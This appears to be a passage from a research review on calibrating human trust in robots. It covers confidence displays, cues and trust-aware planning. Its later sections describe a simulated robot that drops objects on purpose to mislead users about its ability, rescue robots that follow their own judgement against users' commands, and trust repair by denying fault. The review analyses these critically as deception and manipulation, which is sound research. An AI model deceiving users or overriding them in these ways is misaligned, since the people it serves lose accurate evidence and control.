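The problem that is about to make the robot fail may also make its confidence estimate wrong. If poor light hides a box from the camera completely, nothing in the image lowers the software's confidence. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend checking confidence estimates against observed accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which is about software agents rather than robots, suggests testing whether users do better with a figure based on measured performance than with the agent's own statement of confidence.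 A measured figure also has to match the present conditions, because an overall record of 81.5% would never prompt the user in the 100-segment run to take over.

An accurate display doesn't help an operator who is too busy watching the camera image to read it. If she keeps glancing at the display, she has less attention for the boxes. Feedback increased workload in the 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues.

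She may also apply the message to the wrong function. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven ground robots, points out that an operator may trust a robot's terrain mapping but not its path planning. On the obstacle course, "Route choice: 60%" would be clearer than "60%" alone.

Finally, a message can change trust without changing behaviour, which isn't a fault if the user's original choice is still the better one.

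### A confidence report before the task

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested a proficiency report that the robot's software calculated before each task. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could drive the robot or let it drive itself, and could switch at any time. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris pushed the robot off course when it drove itself.

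The software simulated each task 100 times and turned the results into a sentence about the robot's confidence, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group saw these reports, while another saw reports with randomly chosen levels. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

Participants did more of the driving when the report was bad or very bad than when it was good or very good. Fewer tasks ended in failure with the calculated reports than with none. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, which may explain some of this improvement. Giving up could be a sensible choice because participants lost 5 bonus points for failing and 3 for giving up, so giving up was better for anyone with less than a 40% chance of success.

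The calculated reports did not significantly raise trust ratings, but robots that drove well got much higher ratings than robots that often moved at random. The researchers suspect that participants answered the trust questionnaire with only the robot's driving in mind, not the quality of its reports. Participants do seem to have relied partly on the report when choosing the driver.

Participants also tended to follow the random reports, so a report can change who drives even when it contains no information about the robot's chances of success. Because the software calculated the reports before the task, they could not reflect changes during it. Conlon and colleagues note that such reports can quickly go out of date in longer or more complex tasks.

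### An explanation with each recommendation

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) gave people new information at every decision. Participants searched eight buildings in a simulated town. Before they entered each building, a robot scanned it and declared it safe or dangerous, and they chose whether to put on protective gear. The gear slowed them down, but entering a dangerous building without it killed their character, and they had to start again.

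The analysis covered 140 people, each of whom did three missions with one version of the robot. Some had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its recommendations was wrong. Some robots gave only the verdict, while others added either a confidence figure, such as 78%, or a description of what the camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

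The table shows the averages for the robot with the faulty camera.

| Measure | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure except the share of recommendations that people followed. They mainly changed which ones people followed. If exactly one recommendation in six was wrong in each group, the averages imply that people who got only the verdict followed about 78% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones, while people who also got the confidence figure followed about 96% of the correct ones and 28% of the wrong ones. A researcher who measured only overall compliance would have missed most of this improvement.

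The trust ratings are harder to interpret. People rated their trust in the faulty robot at 6.15 when it showed its confidence, close to the 6.39 for the robot that was always right but showed only its verdict. The people who saw the faulty robot's confidence rejected most of its wrong verdicts, although their rating looks like over-trust if judged only by the accuracy of the verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because the extra information made it more useful. The rating probably covers both the verdict and the confidence figure.

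The confidence figure was useful because the robot had several sensors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, and the conflict between the two readings lowered the figure. A robot with only a faulty camera would have had no such conflict to lower its confidence.

Sensor readings can also help users work out which sensor is broken, which a percentage can't. Someone who keeps finding gunmen after the camera has detected none can conclude that the camera is broken and continue to trust the chemical sensor. People who saw a percentage still felt that they understood how the robot made decisions.

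Explanations made no significant difference for the robot that was always right. People followed 88% of its recommendations when they saw its confidence and 93% when they didn't. The difference may be chance, but showing low confidence beside a correct recommendation could also create unnecessary doubt.

### A cue when the user makes the wrong choice

A system can also stay silent until the user seems to trust it too much or too little. Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, developed a way to detect this without asking the user anything. As before, *r* is the machine's reliability and *h* the user's own success rate, and *t* is her trust. The method detects

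- over-trust when *t* > *h* > *r*
- under-trust when *t* < *h* < *r*.

The system can't observe *t*, so it makes an inference from her choice. If she leaves the task to the machine, it infers that *t* is above *h*, and if she does the task herself, that *t* is below *h*. It then only has to determine whether *h* or *r* is higher.

This definition covers only errors in trust that lead to the wrong choice, so a user whose trust is too low but still above *h* gets no cue. The method also assumes that she knows her own success rate. If she takes over because she overestimates her own driving, the system will classify this as under-trust. The cue may still help, since she has made the wrong choice either way.

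In the first of three online experiments, participants flew a simulated drone over a road with potholes. At each checkpoint, they let the software inspect a photo or inspected it themselves. The software was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began. A gauge showed all participants the software's current reliability throughout the flight.

Some participants also got a cue if they chose the software during the storm and had already done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, an unhappy cartoon drone or the text "This choice might not be a good idea."

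With only the gauge, participants inspected 15% of the photos themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. With the text cue, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The other cues also had an effect, but participants who got them inspected only 37% to 42% of the photos themselves in the storm.

During the storm, the group with the text cue was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without a cue. This difference was not statistically significant, but the cue significantly improved a related measure of how well people and software together told damaged from undamaged road. When participants inspected photos themselves in the storm, they were right 86% of the time, so even the group with the text cue used the software too much. These results cover only the 116 of 194 participants who got far enough along the route.

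A second experiment, with 70 people, also covered under-trust. When the weather went from good to bad and back, participants with the text cue inspected 19%, 50% and then 22% of the photos themselves. Participants without the cue inspected between 23% and 28% throughout. Another group without cues started in bad weather and was inspecting 63% by the second bad period. People can therefore learn to adjust without a cue, but it may take more than one weather change.

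In the third experiment, 32 people kept a drone on a narrow course and could take over from the autopilot at any time. The system counted someone as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had flown the drone for more than half of the last 12 seconds. In good weather, the autopilot's success rate was above 90%, compared with about 80% for people steering by hand. Participants without a cue still steered by hand 67% of the time in the first good period, even though the gauge showed high reliability. Many said they took over when the drone seemed about to leave the course.

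Participants with the cue steered by hand 51% of the time in the first period of good weather, 74% in bad weather and 48% when it cleared. Their drones averaged 2.39 metres from the centre of the course, compared with 3.51 metres for participants who had the gauge but no cue, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The autopilot flying alone averaged 2.72 metres, so participants without the cue did worse on average than the autopilot would have done without their help.

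Okamura inferred from the weather whether the person or the machine was better, and checked this in the second and third experiments by measuring people's average success rates. A robot outside the laboratory would have to estimate its own success rate and its current user's. If the two rates were close, many of its cues would be wrong, and these experiments don't show how people would respond to wrong cues.

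The cue also gave participants more help than the gauge, which left them to compare a figure of 50% with their own success rate. That comparison was already built into the cue. Some of the cue's advantage may come from this rather than from its timing. A gauge that also showed the user's own success rate might have worked better.

### Showing the robot's inferred goal

When a user and a robot arm share control, the user often needs to know what the robot is trying to do. The arm may be able to pick up either of two bottles but be moving towards the wrong one. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while its software inferred which object they wanted. The software blended its own commands with theirs, and gave its own more weight as its confidence in that inference increased.

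Participants shelved groceries and sorted rubbish into recycling bins. They did each task without assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with four kinds of feedback, two visual and two spoken. One visual version marked the inferred object with a box on a screen. The other marked every candidate and showed the software's confidence in each (its full belief distribution). One spoken version named the inferred object whenever it changed, and the other also announced the confidence figures above 40%.

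All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the software's inferred goal matched the participant's. They also reduced corrections, measured by how often the inferred goal changed. Neither measure differed significantly between the four, so people worked with the robot about as well when they saw only its best guess as when they saw the full distribution.

Counting changes of goal measures corrections only indirectly. If the robot chose the wrong bottle and the participant gave up and accepted it, the count would include no correction. But if participants had often done this, agreement between the inferred and intended goals would have fallen, and it rose in both tasks.

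Showing the full distribution did not consistently improve trust either. The only significant increase came from the single box in the sorting task, where average trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. For shelving, 52% of participants preferred the screen with all the figures, but only 16% did for sorting, possibly because the sorting table was more cluttered. One participant liked the numbers while shelving but didn't look at them while sorting. Another found the detailed speech so distracting that they couldn't concentrate on the task.

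Showing the robot's inferred goal has a practical advantage over showing a confidence figure because the user can check the goal immediately. She knows which bottle she wants, so she can see whether the box is around the right one before the arm gets there. To check a figure of 90%, she would need to watch many attempts. But she can't tell from the box whether the robot is about to drop the right bottle.

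### When the display is wrong

Suppose a robot displays a 90% success rate but succeeds only 60% of the time. The user succeeds 80% of the time by hand, and her trust in the robot is 0.70, which is already 0.10 too high but still low enough that she correctly drives herself. If she believes the display, her trust rises to 0.90 and the error triples to 0.30. She then hands over control and loses an average of 0.20 successes per segment. If she only partly believes the display, she will still hand over control once her trust rises above 0.80, which is halfway to 0.90.

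The same display does no harm to some users. Someone who succeeds half the time by hand should use the robot anyway, while someone who succeeds 95% of the time will keep driving even if she believes the display. If users start with a trust of 0.70, the display causes a new mistake only for those whose own success rate is between 0.70 and 0.90. Higher stakes can also prevent the mistake. If a robot failure is three times as bad as a manual one, the user who succeeds 80% of the time should hand over control only if the robot's reliability is above 93%, so she keeps driving when the display shows 90%.

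Users may eventually stop believing a false display, as people stopped believing a false label for haptic guidance when the guidance kept missing the target. But if a user gives the display as much weight as a record of 100 attempts and counts successes and failures equally, she takes over only after about 50 segments, when she has already lost 10 successes.

A display that always overstates the robot's reliability can still be useful if it separates good conditions from bad ones. A robot that displays 99% in good light and 90% in the dark is overconfident in both, but an experienced user can learn that the robot is much less reliable when it displays 90%.

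Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested how much this separation matters. Participants worked with two picture classifiers that were each right 80% of the time and requested help when their confidence was low. One based its confidence on the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

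| Average over 50 pictures, first eight participants | Label probability | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Errors that people let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with the second network, even though the classifiers made the same number of mistakes. The pattern was similar in another eight participants. As with the faulty scout robot, people seem to have trusted a machine more when it could identify its own likely errors. The evidence is limited because all 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the company where the researchers worked, and the researchers have applied for a patent on the method. Labelling still pictures is also much simpler than sharing control of a moving robot.

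### Continuous display or occasional signals

A continuous display lets the user check the robot's reliability whenever she wants and notice a gradual decline before it becomes serious, but she has to keep looking at the display. After the 2013 experiment, Yanco recommended giving feedback only when the robot is failing. The drone experiments support part of this advice, since many people did not act on a continuous gauge even during a simulated thunderstorm.

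Whether a continuous display or occasional signals are better depends on how often the signals fail. Suppose reading a continuous display diverts enough attention from other work to lose 0.02 successes per segment, or 2 over the 100-segment run. Two signals, one when the light gets worse and one when it improves, would reduce successes by only 0.04. If the user misses no messages, occasional signals are better. But if the system fails to detect the dark block and she leaves the whole run to the robot, she loses nine successes. The continuous display is better if the system misses more than about 22% of such blocks. If robot failures are three times as bad as manual ones, the limit is only 5%.

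This comparison assumes she always reads and acts on the continuous display. If she overlooked it as often as the system failed to send a signal, occasional signals would be better in both cases.

Another weakness of signalling only when the robot is struggling is that the user isn't told when it has recovered, so after taking over she may drive the rest of the course herself. In the third drone experiment, people intervened too much in good weather, and a system that warned only of poor performance would not have corrected this.

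The system may also need to keep signalling when the user doesn't respond. In the first round of the picture-labelling experiment, the classifier lowered its threshold for requesting help by five points each time someone refused. This avoids pestering a user who has good reason to refuse, but a complacent user would get fewer requests even if the classifier needed help just as often.

For mode switching, the best design is probably a brief signal when the better driver changes from the user to the robot or back, plus a display the user can check for more detail. The display should also show that the monitoring software is running. Otherwise, she can't tell whether silence means the robot is working well or the monitor has failed.

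## Robots that plan around the user's trust

A robot can show the user how reliable it is, and it can also estimate her trust and use that estimate to choose its actions. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) distinguishes work on robots that plan this way from work on calibrating or repairing trust. In practice the two overlap, because almost anything a robot does in front of a user can change her trust.

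### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues developed one of the first such systems in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). A person and a robot arm clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or stops it and picks up the object instead. In an earlier study, inexperienced people often stopped the robot from moving the glass, although it could handle every object.

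The researchers assigned each outcome a reward for the team and told participants the rewards. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the threshold rule to these rewards.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person picks it up | Let the robot continue if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

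The robot's software treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a way of planning a series of actions when their results are uncertain and part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen action, so the software doesn't have to store the whole history. In the trust-POMDP, the robot can see which objects are still on the table but not the person's trust, which the model represents as a whole number from 1 to 7. The software keeps a probability for each level. Every turn has four steps:

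1. The robot reaches for an object, chosen on the basis of these probabilities.
2. The person intervenes or lets it continue. As in OPTIMo, an intervention makes the lower levels of trust more likely.
3. The robot succeeds or fails, or the person picks up the object. The software then predicts how trust has changed: new trust = *k* × old trust + *m* + random variation, where *k* and *m* depend on the object and on what happened to it.
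4. The team receives the reward, and the next turn starts from the updated probabilities.

To predict interventions, the model converts a person's trust into her estimate of the robot's chance of success, then calculates the reward she expects if she lets it continue. If that reward is *x*, she lets it continue with probability 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Someone who gives the robot a 90% chance with the glass expects a reward of 1.8 and lets it continue 86% of the time. Someone who gives it a 60% chance expects −1.8 and lets it continue 14% of the time. With a bottle, the same two people would let it continue 71% and 65% of the time, so even a distrustful person will often let the robot move a bottle.

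Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 online participants, who rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while interventions left it the same or slightly lower. The model predicted people's choices a little better than one in which their expectations never changed. But it had at least three more adjustable parameters, so the better fit is only weak evidence that trust drove the interventions.

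The software then calculates which action gives the highest expected total reward for each possible set of probabilities. An action may be worth taking for its immediate reward, for what it reveals about the person's trust, or for how it changes that trust before a later action. The software has no separate goal of making trust high or accurate.

### Bottles first, glass last

When the robot always succeeds and the person's trust starts low, the best plan is to move the three bottles, then the can, and finally the glass. A plan that ignores trust starts with the glass because it has the highest reward.

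The researchers tested the two plans on 201 people who watched videos of the robot online and 20 people who worked with a real one. Teams earned significantly more when the robot planned around trust, by 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real robot, nobody stopped it from taking the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%.

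Average trust rose similarly under both plans, partly because early successes raised it more than late ones. But under the plan that considered trust, the robot reached for the glass only after trust had risen. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) cites the experiments with people as showing that maximising trust may not improve team performance. More precisely, the experiments show that performance can improve without a higher overall level of trust.

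The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake. A robot that persuaded people to trust it blindly would have scored at least as well. The results are good evidence that the order of tasks can reduce the harm from under-trust, but the experiments did not test over-trust.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues studied over-trust in simulation by giving the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try had an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should always step in. In this case, the robot's best plan was to start with the glass, while trust was low and the person was most likely to stop it.

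The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If she intervened, her trust was already low, so the robot went on to the glass without failing on purpose. If she let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that she would be more likely to stop it.

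The robot gives up a reward of 0.9 by failing with all three bottles. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot try the glass, since 0.12 × 7.8 is about 0.9. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the drop would have to be 38 points. The strategy therefore depends on the robot having a way to fail that gives up little reward.

For comparison, another simulated robot tried to keep trust as high as possible. It reached for the glass first, when the person would probably stop it and so wouldn't see it fail. Over 10,000 runs, its average reward was −1.67, compared with −1.33 for the robot that maximised the team's reward. Maximising trust therefore didn't maximise performance, although the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The test also involved no real people, and assumed that users would react to deliberate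 failures as earlier participants had to failures that seemed genuine.

Chen and colleagues describe these failures as calibrating trust, but the failures don't align trust with the robot's reliability. The robot handles bottles well and the glass badly, so accurate trust would be high for bottles and low for the glass. Dropping the bottles makes the person trust the robot too little with bottles so that she won't trust it too much with the glass. This replaces a dangerous error with a less serious one. The researchers acknowledge that their model represents trust as a single number, so it can't represent different levels of trust for bottles and the glass.

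The simulated robot also had to reach for every object. If it could have left the glass alone, the person would have picked it up for a reward of 0. Even if she had then intervened on every other object, the total would have been 0, better than −1.33.

### Asking for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) let a robot hand difficult tasks to the person supervising it. In their simulation, the robot collects objects from grocery shelves. The team earns 3 points if the robot collects an object itself, 1 if it asks the person to steer the arm, and 0 if the person interrupts it, and the team loses 4 if the robot fails. The robot succeeds 97% of the time when its path is clear and 75% when there are obstacles.

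The software, another POMDP, treats trust as either high or low. Using data from 33 people, the researchers estimated that someone with high trust lets the robot attempt a hard object 94% of the time, and someone with low trust 43% of the time. Under the best policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73.

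Simple arithmetic that ignores any effect on later trust gives almost the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and asking for help is worth 1. The robot should therefore make the attempt only if the person is at least 80% likely to allow it, which requires a probability of about 0.73 that trust is high. Because the two thresholds are so close, the robot seems to adapt to trust much more than it acts to change it.

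The researchers suggest that asking for help with hard objects can also build trust, but the evidence for this is weak. They estimated a 13% chance that a request would change low trust to high, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. Success with a hard object changed low trust to high 64% of the time, while success with an easy one had no effect. The lack of effect from easy successes fits poorly with the bottles-first plan, which depends on them. A model with only two levels of trust may be too coarse to capture small gains.

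Another 18 people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with this robot and 69 with the other, and they gave this robot higher trust ratings. Some of the gap in scores was probably luck, because even a robot that nobody interrupted would average only 80.8 points if its success rates were the same as before. The scoring also favours requests, because the person collects the object after a request or an interruption but earns a point only after a request.

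Interrupting was rarely justified in this task, because letting the robot try a hard object was better whenever its chance of success was above 57%, and its actual chance was 75%. By asking for help, the robot made under-trust less harmful without necessarily correcting it.

### When user and robot want different things

A robot may also have to choose between following the user and pursuing a goal it calculates is better. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two bottles. Participants said which bottle they wanted to pick up, and the researchers then set the other as the better goal.

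The study compared a robot that followed the user, one that always went to the better bottle, and one that used mutual adaptation. With mutual adaptation, the software estimated the user's goal and her adaptability, meaning how likely she was to switch to the robot's goal when they disagreed. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each time step of disagreement subtracted 0.32, so disagreeing for about three steps was worthwhile if it persuaded her to switch. If the software inferred that she would insist on her own goal, the robot followed her.

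| Robot's policy | Which bottle it reached | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the user | 15 of 17 users stayed with their first choice in all three attempts | Highest |
| Mutual adaptation | 9 of 16 users switched to the better bottle by the last attempt | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always goes to the better bottle | The better bottle every time | Lowest |

So the robot that always followed the user had the highest trust ratings and the worst performance. Users trusted the mutually adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always went to the better bottle, and not significantly less than the one that always followed the user. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of trust in this second comparison.

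The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and nothing showed users why one was better. To them, a robot that ignored the joystick was doing its part badly, so their low trust was reasonable. The researchers told the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but don't report warning the people whose robot always went to the better bottle. This may explain part of the difference in trust.

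A rescue robot could save lives by disobeying its user. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023), 16 students played a simulated rescue game with two robots. Only the robots could detect a gas leak that might cause an explosion, so a student might tell a robot to go to one building when another was more urgent. Li and Zhang measured a robot's autonomy by how likely it was to follow its own judgement in such a conflict.

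The software estimated trust from the commands that passed between the student and the robots. It raised or lowered the robots' autonomy to match, aiming to improve both team performance and people's acceptance of the robots. The robots could also try to build trust at the start of a game and after losing it, for example by explaining their decisions. Unlike the trust-POMDP, this system follows a rule instead of calculating which plan would earn the most reward.

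In the comparison condition, the robots' autonomy stayed at a level based on the trust each student had reported after practising. With the adaptive robots, teams avoided an explosion in almost every game, significantly more often than in the comparison condition, and students sent fewer commands. All 16 students preferred the adaptive robots, though two said people should still be able to override them manually. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of changing the robots' autonomy.

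A rule that matches a robot's autonomy to the user's trust doesn't take the robot's reliability into account. If a user wrongly distrusts a robot that has found a gas leak, the rule makes the robot more likely to obey her and leave the leak alone. If she over-trusts a robot with a broken gas sensor, the rule makes it more likely to ignore her correct instructions. Li and Zhang's list of trust-repair methods also includes apologising and denying fault, which could raise her trust without giving her evidence that the robot is reliable.

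### Accurate trust, high trust or team performance

These systems have different targets. Kaniarasu and colleagues stated accurate trust as the ideal, while Li and Zhang try to preserve trust and Chen and colleagues maximise the team's reward. High trust is the hardest target to defend, because a robot can raise trust by hiding its weaknesses. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) sets appropriate reliance as the design objective, rather than maximum acceptance.

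It is harder to decide whether a robot should aim for accurate trust or for team performance. If a user knows how reliable she and the robot are, and chooses correctly on that basis, a false belief about the robot can't improve her result. The two aims conflict when she makes some other mistake. In the 100-segment run, the overconfident user did better if she trusted the robot too much, so a robot that maximised performance would exaggerate its reliability to her.

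The exaggeration improves performance only while the user remains overconfident and the consequences of failure don't change. This weakens the defence that accurate trust was only ever a means to better performance. Someone must also decide what counts as good performance, and users in the two-bottle experiment had no reason to agree with the researchers' choice.

### Is steering trust manipulation?

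A robot that drops a bottle on purpose gives the user false evidence about what it can do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers robots problematic if their processes involve deception or violate the Kantian requirement of "respect for humanity". The user may make the right decision about the glass, but only because the designers deceived her.

Deception may also stop working once people know about it. Chen and colleagues assume that users don't expect the robot to deceive them. A user who knew that robots sometimes dropped things deliberately might take a real failure for another trick. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) tested a related case with displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who knew that deception was possible trusted the display less, whether or not it deceived them, so deceptive robots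 could make people trust honest ones less.

The main argument for deliberate failure is that it can protect the user. Dropping a sealed bottle does almost no harm, while a broken glass might injure her. Chen and colleagues add that a warning may not be enough, because drivers may ignore Tesla's warnings after Autopilot has worked well for thousands of miles. In *Trust-aware control in proximate human-robot teaming*, Washburn, Matsumoto and Riek (2021) also suggest that a robot could deliberately behave less reliably when the user's trust is too high.

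This argument is strongest when the danger is serious and no honest method would work. But the table-clearing simulation didn't compare deliberate failure with a warning or a refusal. In Okamura's drone experiment, a short text cue changed many people's behaviour when a reliability gauge did not. A robot can also refuse without speaking, by stopping before it reaches the glass.

A robot can also mislead people without deceiving them outright. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. When a robot moves the bottles first, the user sees real successes. These help her reach an accurate level of trust if the robot handles the glass just as well, but encourage her to over-trust it if it usually drops glasses.

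Washburn and colleagues cite research suggesting that failures during training help people form realistic expectations and make them less complacent. These failures don't have to be deceptive. A trainer can announce in advance that the robot will fail in some exercises. The robot could also practise with an unbreakable glass, so that the user sees its actual weakness. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people with low expectations of a robot recovered more trust after an error than people with high expectations.

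Another approach is to accept the user's current trust and change how the robot works. Washburn and colleagues describe a vehicle by Xu and Dudek that drives more slowly and steers more smoothly when OPTIMo detects a clear loss of trust. People reported working more efficiently with a mildly cautious version than with one that did not adjust. The slower speed gives the user more time to step in and doesn't mislead her about the vehicle's abilities.

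But if the user's trust fell without good reason, the vehicle loses time and she may continue to under-trust it. If she over-trusts the vehicle, it may not adjust at all, because her trust hasn't fallen. To protect her, the vehicle has to slow down or hand over control when its own chance of success is low, regardless of how much she trusts it.
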